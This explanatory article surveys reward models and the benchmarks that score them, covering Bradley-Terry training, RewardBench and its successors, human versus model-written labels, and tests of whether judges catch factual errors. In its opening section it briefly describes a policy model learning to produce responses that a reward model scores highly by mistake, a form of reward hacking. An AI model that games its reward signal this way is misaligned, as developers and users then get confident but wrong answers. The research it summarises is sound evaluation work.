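# Benchmarks for reward models on knowledge-intensive and long-form responses

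## What reward models are and how benchmarks score them

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and rates how good the response is, usually with a single number. Developers typically make one by training a copy of a language model to predict which of two responses to the same prompt people marked as better. Training the reward model is the middle step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

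Reward models judge responses that can't be checked automatically, which includes most of what people ask a language model. A program can check code by running unit tests, or a maths answer by comparing it with an answer key, so those tasks don't need a reward model. A reward model benchmark is a collection of prompts and responses for which somebody has already decided which response is better. The score is how often the reward model agrees.

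### What reward models are for

In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy model) writes several responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, uses only each response's score relative to the others in its group, which it calculates by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the best response gets +1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the two in the middle get 0 and have no effect. Over many thousands of prompts, the policy model increasingly produces the kinds of responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

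Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy model's weights. The policy model writes N responses, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score, even if it confidently states something false.

Developers also use reward models to filter data. In rejection sampling, a language model writes many responses to existing prompts, the reward model ranks them, and the top-ranked responses become training data for the next model. Meta did this for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the applications into these same groups, according to whether the reward model is used while a finished model answers, while developers assemble data, or during training.

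### Classifiers and the Bradley-Terry model

The last layer of an ordinary language model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a classifier reward model, the developer replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number.

The training data contain no numbers, though, only choices between pairs. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If responses y1 and y2 have scores r1 and r2, then

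P(y1 beats y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The reward model in effect predicts that a person would pick the first response roughly three times in four. Training then minimises, on average over all the pairs, the loss

log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person actually made. If the person chose the response with score 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other one, it is 1.31. The loss is also steeper in the second case (a slope of 0.73 against 0.27), so the pairs that the model gets wrong pull hardest on its weights.

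Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and training does not fix where zero lies. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores that different classifiers gave to the same set of responses and found that the distributions varied widely in shape and few were centred on zero. A score of 2.0 therefore has no fixed meaning by itself. It has to be read against the score of another response to the same prompt, which is one reason why benchmarks use comparisons.

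### Generative reward models and implicit rewards

A generative reward model writes its judgment as text. Given a prompt and two responses, it writes "A" or "B", often after some reasoning. It can also rate one response at a time. General-purpose models can do this without further training when prompted to act as judges, and some developers train dedicated models. Many judge against a rubric, a list of criteria written by a person or by the model itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that on reasoning tasks, generative reward models typically outperform classifiers built on the same base model, especially at picking the best of several candidate answers. They are also slower and cost more to run, which matters when a training run requires millions of judgments.

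Reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, but a generative judge may only write "A" or "B" to name the better of two. Developers usually get a number by pairing the new response with a reference response and using the probability the judge assigns to the token that names the new one. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs, but most of its lead disappeared when each model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the use of token probabilities. After a judge has reasoned to a verdict, the probability of the verdict token tends to be close to 1, so narrow and large wins get similar scores. Basing the reward on rankings instead, for instance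 by counting how many other responses to the same prompt a response beats, raised the trained model's result on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 from 35.8% to 41.3%. The study used a single small base model, but it shows that skill at the comparisons in a benchmark doesn't necessarily carry over to a developer's intended use.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model still defines an implicit reward for each response. This reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before training. Benchmarks can score this reward like any other reward.

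### One benchmark item from start to finish

In an invented benchmark item, the prompt is "When did the Suez Canal open?" The chosen response, which the benchmark labels as better, reads: "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869. It gave ships a direct route between the Mediterranean and the Red Sea, so that they no longer had to sail around Africa." The rejected response is identical except that the year is 1871.

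To test a classifier, the evaluator has it score the chosen and rejected responses separately, each together with the prompt. If the chosen response scores higher, say 2.0 against 1.0, the item counts as a win and the mark is 1. If the scores are reversed, the mark is 0. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so 2.00 against 1.99 is also a win, as is −3.1 against −3.4. With a generative reward model, the evaluator can ask for a rating of each response or show both and ask which is better.

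A reward model's pairwise accuracy is the share of these two-response comparisons it gets right. A model that gets 150 out of 200 right has a pairwise accuracy of 75%, and guessing gives 50%. Many newer benchmarks instead use a best-of-four test, with one chosen response and three rejected ones. The reward model gets an item right only if it scores the chosen response above all three, so guessing gives 25%. The benchmark's makers fix the four responses in advance and know which one is right. This differs from best-of-N sampling, which has a similar name but uses N responses that the policy model has just written, with no answer key.

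All these scores are measured against the gold label, which marks the response the benchmark counts as better. Anyone can check the label for the Suez Canal example in an encyclopedia, but labels are rarely that easy to check.

### RewardBench and its successors

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in March 2024, made this kind of item the standard test. Before then, developers mostly tested new reward models on held-out parts of older preference datasets. Accuracy on those sets reaches at most between 60 and 70%, because the people who labelled them disagreed so often. Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs with a definite reason to prefer one response, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other, so that a good reward model should be right every time. They kept the older sets as a fifth category but gave it half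 weight, because those sets are noisy and don't have a clearly defined task.

| Category | Items | What separates chosen from rejected | Accuracy of the overall leader, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Mostly a strong model's answer against a much weaker one's | 96.9% |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Two answers of similar quality, or a polished answer that misses the request | 76.8% |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a harmful request against compliance; for harmless requests that merely sound alarming, an answer against a refusal | 92.2% |
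| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics against a version with an error | 97.3% |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Preferences from older datasets | 74.3% |

ArmoRM, a classifier built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest weighted average, at 89.0%. It scored 97.3% on Reasoning, where the right and wrong versions of many code items differ by only one or two tokens. This shows that a small classifier can detect very small differences.

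In one Chat Hard subset of 134 items, the rejected response is a good answer to a slightly different question. Starling-RM-34B, another classifier, was right on 91.9% of the difficult pairs from an ordinary chat test but on only 31.3% of these. Random guessing would get about 50%, so something about the off-target answers raised their scores, quite possibly their polish.

Reward models soon became too strong for RewardBench. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists RewardBench scores for a range of classifiers, several above 90% and the best, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, at 95.1%. The same model gets 76.5% on RewardBench 2, one of its harder successors. According to Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a drop of about 20 points is typical, though part of it comes from the switch to a best-of-four format. They also found that scores on the two benchmarks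 tracked each other less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves. This hints that some developers had, knowingly or not, tuned their models to the first version, in which case the last few points of those models' RewardBench scores came from familiarity with the benchmark.

### Why facts and length make a response hard to judge

When a program has a bug, the evidence is on the page. A patient reader can trace the loop and find the mistake without knowing anything beyond the programming language. The two Suez Canal answers offer nothing to trace. They have the same grammar, tone and length, and no amount of rereading will show which year is wrong. The judge must already have the date, or else look it up. This is what makes a response knowledge-intensive: its correctness depends on facts about the world that the text cannot supply. (Sometimes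 the text gives a partial clue. If both answers added that the work began in 1859 and took ten years, 1871 would no longer add up, and a careful judge could catch the error by arithmetic.)

A classifier that has not learned the relevant fact will still almost always score one response slightly higher than the other, and it will pick the right one about half the time by luck. A single result therefore shows very little, and only accuracy over many items can distinguish knowledge from guessing.

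Generative reward models write a critique to explain their choice, but the critique can be flawed even when the choice is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared critiques from these models, used as judges, with ones people had written about the same pairs of responses. It counted the critique as flawed in 26% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, and in 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, the judge calls two answers on the causes of the French Revolution factually correct and picks the first for its better structure. The human annotator also picked the first, but because the second contained historical inaccuracies. A benchmark would mark the judge correct on this item even though it missed the errors. The percentages are probably somewhat too high, because another language model measured how closely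 each critique matched the human one, and a sound objection that the annotator had not thought of would count against the judge. Even so, a correct choice is weak evidence that the judge found what was wrong with the other response.

Long responses raise a different difficulty. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks mostly used responses of tens to hundreds of tokens, while a response of thousands of tokens also has to stay coherent as a whole and avoid contradicting itself. If the sentence about the canal were part of a 3,000-token history of shipping, the wrong year would take up only a token or two, and perhaps a hundred other claims around it could also be false.

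Two histories of that length, written separately, will never differ in just one date. One may have the wrong year for the canal but an excellent explanation of how steamships changed the trade, while the other may get every date right but contradict itself halfway through. A classifier has to reduce all of a response's strengths and faults to one number, and the benchmark has to reduce the comparison to one gold label, although two sensible readers could weigh the faults differently. A reward model that loses such an item gets a 0 whether it missed an error or weighed the same errors differently from whoever set the label.

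## Who decides which response is better: the public, experts or other models

Benchmark makers take their gold labels from one of four sources: votes by ordinary users, annotators with some expertise, a program that compares the response with a known answer, or another language model. If the source is often wrong about facts, a reward model can earn a high score by making the same mistakes.

The usual definition of accuracy leaves out who decides which response is better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives this definition, in which the chosen response in each item has the higher true quality. But developers use accuracy largely because they can compute it without knowing the true quality, by using preference labels instead.

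### Votes by users, and answers a program can check

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous language models and vote for the one they prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 of these votes, cast by 6,120 people on responses from 20 models, as one half of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

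Voters have an advantage over hired annotators because they wrote the prompt and know whether they wanted two lines or two pages. They are at a disadvantage when judging facts, because people mostly ask factual questions when they don't know the answer. A visitor who asks when the Suez Canal opened, and gets 1869 from one model and 1871 from the other, can look up the date before voting. If they don't, they will probably vote for whichever response reads better.

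The other half of the benchmark is based on correctness rather than preference. Frick and colleagues wanted labels that the style of a response can't influence, so they took questions from five existing tests whose answers a program can check. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, GPQA covers graduate-level science, and the other three cover mathematics, code and instruction following. For each question, a language model writes 32 responses, the program marks them, and the reward model chooses between a right one and a wrong one. Both come from the same model, which made its errors without being asked to. Frick and colleagues mostly discarded questions that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, partly because a rare success on a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess after nonsensical reasoning.

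| Judge | Agreement with votes | Correctness, average of five tests | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted as a judge | 67.3% | 68% | 81% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 77% | 59% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 64% | 57% |
| A rule that goes by length alone | 59.8% | 46% | 48% | 48% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 70% | 57% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 62% | 55% |

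The length rule matches users' votes slightly better than Nemotron, a reward model with 340 billion parameters, but Nemotron beats it by 15 points on the correctness pairs. OffsetBias also loses to the length rule on votes but ranked third of the sixteen judges on correctness. A developer who chose a reward model by its agreement with users would have passed over one of the better models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

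When a program marks a multiple-choice answer, the label is very reliable but covers only the final choice. A response that reaches the right option through two false statements about the Ottoman Empire still counts as correct. The method also needs a question with one short answer, and "Why did the Ottoman Empire collapse?" doesn't have one. A person or a model has to judge responses that run to several paragraphs.

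### Whether people reward accuracy

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what influences people's ratings of answers. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers) from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

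In a second experiment, the three researchers told the language models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers marked the responses for errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
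| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident responses contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them, even though the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They may not have had time. They earned 60 pence per pair at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent under three minutes checking two responses for several kinds of error.

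The researchers' own figures are rough. They marked 300 examples for each error type, spread over five instructions, so each percentage in the last column is based on about sixty responses, and changing a few verdicts would change the order. They also knew what they were looking for. But the gap between their figures and the crowdworkers' is too wide to be explained by small samples.

Annotators' overall impression of a response also affects how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues included some irrelevant responses, written for a different prompt, and crowdworkers marked them down for factual errors even though their facts were no worse than those in other responses. People who had just checked a response for errors also gave overall ratings that tracked those errors more closely. Benchmark makers can therefore get labels that better reflect accuracy by having annotators check the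 facts before they choose.

Citations should make a response easier to check. Search Arena, a branch of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, collected 12,652 votes in the spring of 2025. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was attached to in about 800 of the conversations. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see which features were associated with winning votes. Citations that supported the claim had a positive coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient, 0.273. With everything else equal, a one-unit advantage in either on the study's normalised scale corresponds to about a 57% chance of winning. This is only a correlation, and responses with many irrelevant citations may have had other attractions, but the similar coefficients suggest that users were not opening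 the links.

Researchers seem to read citations differently. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers judged answers to scientific questions. A response's chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points when its lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, but rose by 1.8 points when its citations were spread over a wider range of sources. A set of 169 comparisons, labelled by annotators with or working towards doctorates, showed effects in the same direction. Those annotators also penalised responses whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list.

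Some of the contrast with Search Arena may come from the statistical methods, since Hou and colleagues separate the number of citations from their variety and Miroyan and colleagues don't. A preference for fewer, more varied citations also doesn't prove that the annotators checked them. They could open the sources, but the analysis doesn't measure whether a source supported the claim.

A vote shows that the person asking was satisfied, which may be all there is to know on a question of tone or layout, but it is weak evidence that a date or dosage is right.

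### Experts with a reference answer

The obvious remedy is to have annotators who know the subject compare the responses with a trusted answer. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons on 15 topics, from engineering to law. About five sixths of the comparisons are in English and the rest are in Chinese. Responses average a few hundred words.

The English questions come from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the reply that users ranked highest became the candidate reference answer. The Chinese questions come from practice papers for university entrance and from postgraduate entrance exams, with reference answers written by teachers and professors. Two expert annotators reviewed every reference answer, and Fan and colleagues discarded any that either annotator found invalid.

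The human-written responses are other replies from the same Reddit thread with similar numbers of votes, or students' exam answers with similar marks. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B wrote the rest. A pair can contain two human responses, two model responses, or one of each.

Ten annotators with a relevant background, or at least relevant courses, did the labelling. They first listed the key points in the reference, then looked for those points in each response, and finally chose the more informative and complete one or declared a tie. Two people judged each pair independently and took about seven minutes over it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.65. Kappa discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

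kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree on 40% of pairs by luck, a kappa of 0.65 means they actually agreed on 79%. That is respectable for a task like this, though it leaves one pair in five on which two careful people differed. (The pay was $2 for a question with four to six comparisons, or roughly $3 to $4 an hour, which is very little for expert work.)

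The accuracy of a label depends on the reference. One question in LFQA-E is why kidney stone pain doesn't get worse when the patient drinks more. According to the reference, the extra urine helps push the stone out, and one response offers a similar explanation. The other is from someone who has been in hospital with kidney stones and says the pain does get worse. Annotators choose the first response, and would do so even if the patient were right, because they give credit for points in the reference and the patient's reply contains none of them.

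Fan and colleagues then tested automatic judges on the same pairs and included the reference answer in the input. Three annotators with doctorates provided a human baseline.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with doctorates | 83.3% | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.8% | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| o1-mini | 62.9% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek-distilled version | 65.7% | 53.2% | 59.5% |
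| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 version | 64.9% | 51.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 53.6% | 54.0% |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the reference) | 55.5% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.0% | 48.3% | 52.2% |
| Length alone | 42.8% | 52.6% | 47.7% |

RM-R1 is a family of generative reward models that reason before giving a verdict, while the two Skywork models are classifiers. The classifiers do about as well as ROUGE, which counts shared words. They almost never produce a tie, so they get nearly every tied pair wrong, but excluding those pairs raises their scores to only 55–58%. Developers train such classifiers on prompts and responses without a reference, so the unfamiliar input may partly explain their poor results. The length rule, which agreed with nearly 60% of the Chatbot Arena votes, does not help here.

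GPT-5, a 2025 model, was the strongest single model in the test but trailed the human baseline by 17 points. Elaborate set-ups did better in English. For example, ChatEval, which has several copies of GPT-4o debate the two responses, reached 70.7% in English but 49.9% in Chinese.

Fan and colleagues read the written verdicts of several models to find out why judges fail, and sorted the mistakes into four kinds. In most cases, the judge either fails to identify or separate the key points in a response, or doesn't penalise irrelevant or false material. Less often, it contradicts itself while reasoning or gives its verdict in the wrong format. The first two kinds are failures of reading, since the judge had the reference answer. LFQA-E therefore measures whether a judge can compare two long answers with a reference, which is narrower than knowledge.

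A few results seem to be accidents of the set-up. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output, and DeepSeek-R1's English score fell from 59.6% at a temperature of 1 to 2.7% at 0. Poor judgment alone wouldn't produce a score that low, so the model was presumably failing to give a usable verdict. One small Qwen model gained ten points when the prompt told it to put its answer inside a tag. Differences of two or three points between judges in the table probably mean little.

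The same reward models score much higher on other benchmarks. On RM-Bench, which tests subtle errors and differences in style, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gets 69.5% and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gets 72.6%. The two RM-R1 models get 71.8% and 75.6% on RM-Bench, against 58 to 60% on LFQA-E. Fan and colleagues also list 75.3% and 71.8% for the two Skywork models under RewardBench, but these figures are some 20 points too low for the original RewardBench and appear to come from RewardBench 2. If so, the raw scores understate the drop on LFQA-E, because random guessing gets 25% on most of RewardBench 2 and close to 50% on LFQA-E.

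Developers can learn only a limited amount from these scores because GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B wrote the responses. Both models were well behind the best when Fan and colleagues published, and they are further behind now. Fan and colleagues say they chose them because answers from stronger models such as GPT-4o would have been harder for the annotators to tell apart, and so more expensive to label. The benchmark therefore leaves out the comparisons a reward model has to make when it helps train a strong model, where errors are presumably rarer and harder to spot. Judges may do worse on those comparisons. On the Chinese pairs, every judge did markedly worse when both responses came from models, and DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 14.2 points.

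### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a share e of the gold labels is wrong, and that these errors have nothing to do with the reward model's own. A reward model with true accuracy a then agrees with the label in two situations: when both are right, and when both are wrong. (With only two responses to choose from, two wrong verdicts are the same verdict.) Its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

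A reward model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, on a benchmark with 10% wrong labels.

| Share of wrong labels | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge with 90% true accuracy | Score of a judge with 80% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 20% | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| 30% | 70% | 66% | 62% |

The better judge stays ahead, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't restore the lead. A benchmark with 16,000 pairs will score the 90% judge very close to 82%, and one with a million pairs will score it closer still. The extra pairs do make it easier to tell two judges apart after noise has narrowed the gap between their scores.

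Nobody can observe e directly, but the agreement between two sets of labellers gives an idea of it. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts re-judge 100 of the Search Arena votes. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time. If every pair has a right answer, and users and experts err equally often and independently, then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

and e is 20%. On such labels a perfect reward model would score 80%. The estimate is probably too harsh on the users. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the user knows what they were after, and fewer than a fifth of the prompts were plain factual look-ups, so some of the disagreement is a difference in taste.

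The assumption most likely to fail is that a judge's mistakes are independent of the benchmark's labeling errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, two judges that are each right on 90% of pairs can get very different scores. Judge A, whose mistakes are independent of the labeling errors, scores 82%. Judge B, whose mistakes fall on exactly the mislabeled pairs, scores 100% and ranks above a perfect judge, which would score 90%.

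Real cases are milder, but the bias is in the same direction. If voters tend to miss errors in confident prose, the wrong labels will be concentrated in pairs where the false answer is the confident one. A reward model that also favors confident prose will then score higher on those pairs than one that detects the errors.

### Labels written by a language model

Shared mistakes are a particular worry when a language model produces the labels, because language models learn from much the same text and developers often train one on the output of another. If the labelling model favours neat headings, or wrongly dates the canal's opening to 1871, a judge with the same bias or error scores higher. The benchmark then partly measures resemblance to the labeller. This circularity objection is strongest for facts the labelling model hasn't learned, because the label is then a guess that only a similar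 model is likely to reproduce.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which response is better. It collects responses from 14 language models to about 3,200 prompts, mostly from real conversations. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo listed five features of a good response, then scored every response on a five-point scale by how well it met them. Pairing responses with different scores produced more than 18,000 pairs. GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer as GPT-4 Turbo, ranked first overall among 19 judges.

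GPT-4o's overall lead comes from the pairs about harmlessness, where, as Zhou and colleagues note, some language models give neutral verdicts because of their safety policies. On the pairs about helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a rival developer, agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's labels 83.8% of the time, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4o, so the breakdown doesn't support circularity as the explanation for the lead.

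Zhou and colleagues asked three people to judge a random sample of 200 pairs, and their helpfulness judgments matched GPT-4 Turbo's 75.4% of the time. Twelve of the 19 judges agreed with GPT-4 Turbo more often than that on the full set of helpfulness pairs. Either those twelve are better judges than the annotators, or they share preferences with GPT-4 Turbo that people don't have. Both are plausible, and measuring agreement with GPT-4 Turbo can't show which is true.

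Models also seem to have preferences of their own, which vary from model to model. Hou and colleagues gave four language models the same scientific answers that the researchers had judged. All four favoured varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork-Critic-70B, a dedicated generative reward model, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose a response when its lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear effect. A benchmark labelled by Skywork-Critic would penalise heavily cited answers and give lower scores to judges that didn't.

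On the English half of LFQA-E, GPT-4o agreed with o1-mini, also from OpenAI, at a kappa of 0.43 and with DeepSeek-V3 at 0.40. On the Chinese half, it agreed more with DeepSeek-V3. Sharing a developer made little difference on this benchmark, which weakens the simplest version of the objection, that a model's labels will always favor other models from the same developer.

Model-written labels have practical advantages. A language model can label 18,000 pairs for far less than people would charge, and it applies the same instructions to every pair. Its labels may also be no noisier than the alternatives. Zhou and colleagues' annotators agreed with RewardBench's helpfulness labels 74.8% of the time, and with GPT-4 Turbo's labels slightly more often. For factual questions, the benchmark maker can also give the labelling model a trusted answer, so that it only has to compare the responses with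 that answer.

People can also check the results, though what a check can show depends on its size. A sample of 200 pairs is enough to show that roughly a quarter of the labels are in dispute, but too small to show whether human labels would rank the judges differently. Each judge's accuracy on 200 pairs has a margin of error of five or six points, and the top six judges on RMB's helpfulness pairs are within three points of one another.

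## Testing whether reward models notice factual errors

RewardBench 2 devotes 475 of its 1,865 items to factual errors. Language models wrote the responses and supplied the gold labels. To make the labels more reliable, Malik and colleagues kept an item only if two models from different developers agreed on its labels.

### How the Factuality items are made

The prompts are questions that people typed into a chatbot. They come from WildChat, a project that collects conversations with users' consent. The prompts had not been released before, so developers could not have trained on them. Malik and colleagues also checked them for overlap with twenty widely used tests of language models.

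Nine models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote responses. They wrote some from the original prompt alone and others from the prompt plus an instruction to make subtle factual errors.

GPT-4o then sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, and each item combined one accurate response with three inaccurate ones. Next, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw all four and picked the most accurate. If it picked a different one from GPT-4o, Malik and colleagues threw the item out, which removed about 30% of them. They spot-checked the rest by hand. (In the mathematics part they checked every item.)

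One of the surviving items is a question about the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket. A rejected response mentions a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another says each innings of a Test match is limited to 90 minutes. The third says each team plays at least four innings, when the two teams play at most four in total. A reader who has never watched cricket might doubt the bonus because of its silly name, but would have to know the rules to catch the other two errors.

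Claude 3.7 Sonnet's check confirms that the chosen response is the best of the four, which is enough for scoring. It can't catch a factual error that Claude shares with GPT-4o. The check also removes items on which the two models disagree, which probably include many of the hardest ones. The remaining errors are mostly ones that both models could detect.

### Natural errors are harder to catch than planted ones

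Before settling on this design, Malik and colleagues compared three versions. In the first, all the rejected responses contained natural errors, which models had made without being told to. The second used only planted errors, and the third mixed the two. Reward models did worst on the natural errors.

Using only natural errors would have left too few items, so the final set combines 213 natural and 269 planted cases. These add up to 482, so a few presumably dropped out later. Malik and colleagues also tried taking all four responses from the same model, but this didn't clearly change the difficulty.

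A likely explanation is that a model can plant an error only if it has learned the correct fact. It would normally assign the false sentence a low probability, and so will a reward model built on a similar language model. Natural errors are false statements that the model assigned a high probability when it wrote them, and a reward model trained on much the same text will often do the same.

Benchmarks built from planted errors probably overstate how many errors a reward model catches in use, because a policy model's own errors aren't inserted deliberately. For example, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the chat part of RM-Bench as 129 prompts, with chosen responses by GPT-4o and rejected responses made by inserting factual errors into the chosen ones. A reward model could do very well on these pairs and still miss most of the mistakes GPT-4o makes on its own.

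The ranking of reward models is more trustworthy than their scores. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85, so a reward model that was good at catching planted errors was usually good at catching natural ones. That is enough to tell a good reward model from a poor one, but not to separate two good ones. A correlation of 0.85 leaves 28% of the variance unexplained (1 − 0.85² = 0.28), and much of the agreement comes from the wide gap between the best and worst models. Two reward models three points apart on planted errors could easily swap places on natural ones.

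### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The scores below come from the version of the paper Malik and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026. All the models in it date from 2025 or earlier. Random guessing scores 25% on Factuality.

| Reward model | Type | Factuality | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 84.6% | 84.1% |
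| Claude Opus 4 | Generative | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Classifier | 81.3% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Classifier | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Generative | 73.3% | 75.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Generative | 67.4% | 77.7% |

A model's average score on the leaderboard is a poor guide to its Factuality score. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the fifth-highest average, but on Factuality it scores seven points below Claude Opus 4 and nine points below an 8-billion-parameter classifier.

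Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is odd, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already picked the chosen response in every one of these items. That was the condition for keeping them. Luck accounts for part of the drop. Suppose that Claude either knew which response was best or guessed among the four. To agree with GPT-4o on 70% of the original items, it would have had to know 60% and guess another 10% correctly. On a second attempt at the surviving items, it would know most of them and guess a quarter of the rest:

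(0.60 + 0.10 × 0.25) / 0.70 = 89%

Its actual score is 16 points lower. GPT-4o did even worse, scoring 56.8% according to *VERA* (2026), which reprints published scores. GPT-4o had itself sorted the responses in those items into accurate and inaccurate.

Both models had to judge accuracy during construction, but the standard rating prompt in the test tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Malik and colleagues tried two ways of questioning each generative model and reported the better one, but a judge that weighs creativity against accuracy can recognise a false statement and still prefer the response that contains it.

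Two studies from the spring of 2026 show how much the procedure matters. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had judge models rate responses from 1 to 10 using the standard prompt, with reasoning turned off. They then separately tested averaging eight ratings of each response and adding a sentence that told the judge to focus on factual correctness. For 300 of the items, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, showed the judge all four responses together with a prompt about factual reliability. They then repeated this with the responses in seven different orders and combined the results.

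| Procedure | Date | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating per response | April 2026 | 76.4% | 71.6% |
| One rating, with the sentence about facts | April 2026 | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Average of eight ratings | April 2026 | 86.7% | 84.7% |
| Average of eight, with the sentence about facts | April 2026 | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| All four responses together, one order | March 2026 | 86.0% | 86.3% |
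| All four together, seven orders combined | March 2026 | 91.3% | 89.7% |

Averaging several ratings raised GPT-5.4's score by ten points, although the model's knowledge did not change. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. Lail and Markham counted a tie for first place as a wrong answer, and across the benchmark 20.4% of items ended in ties with single ratings, compared with 4.5% when eight ratings were averaged. Malik and colleagues give partial credit for ties, so the single-rating scores in this table are lower than they would be on the official leaderboard.

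The sentence about facts helped little when the judge gave only one rating, and the changes were within the margin of error of about four points. The wording of the standard prompt is therefore probably not the main reason judges fail, at least for these two models.

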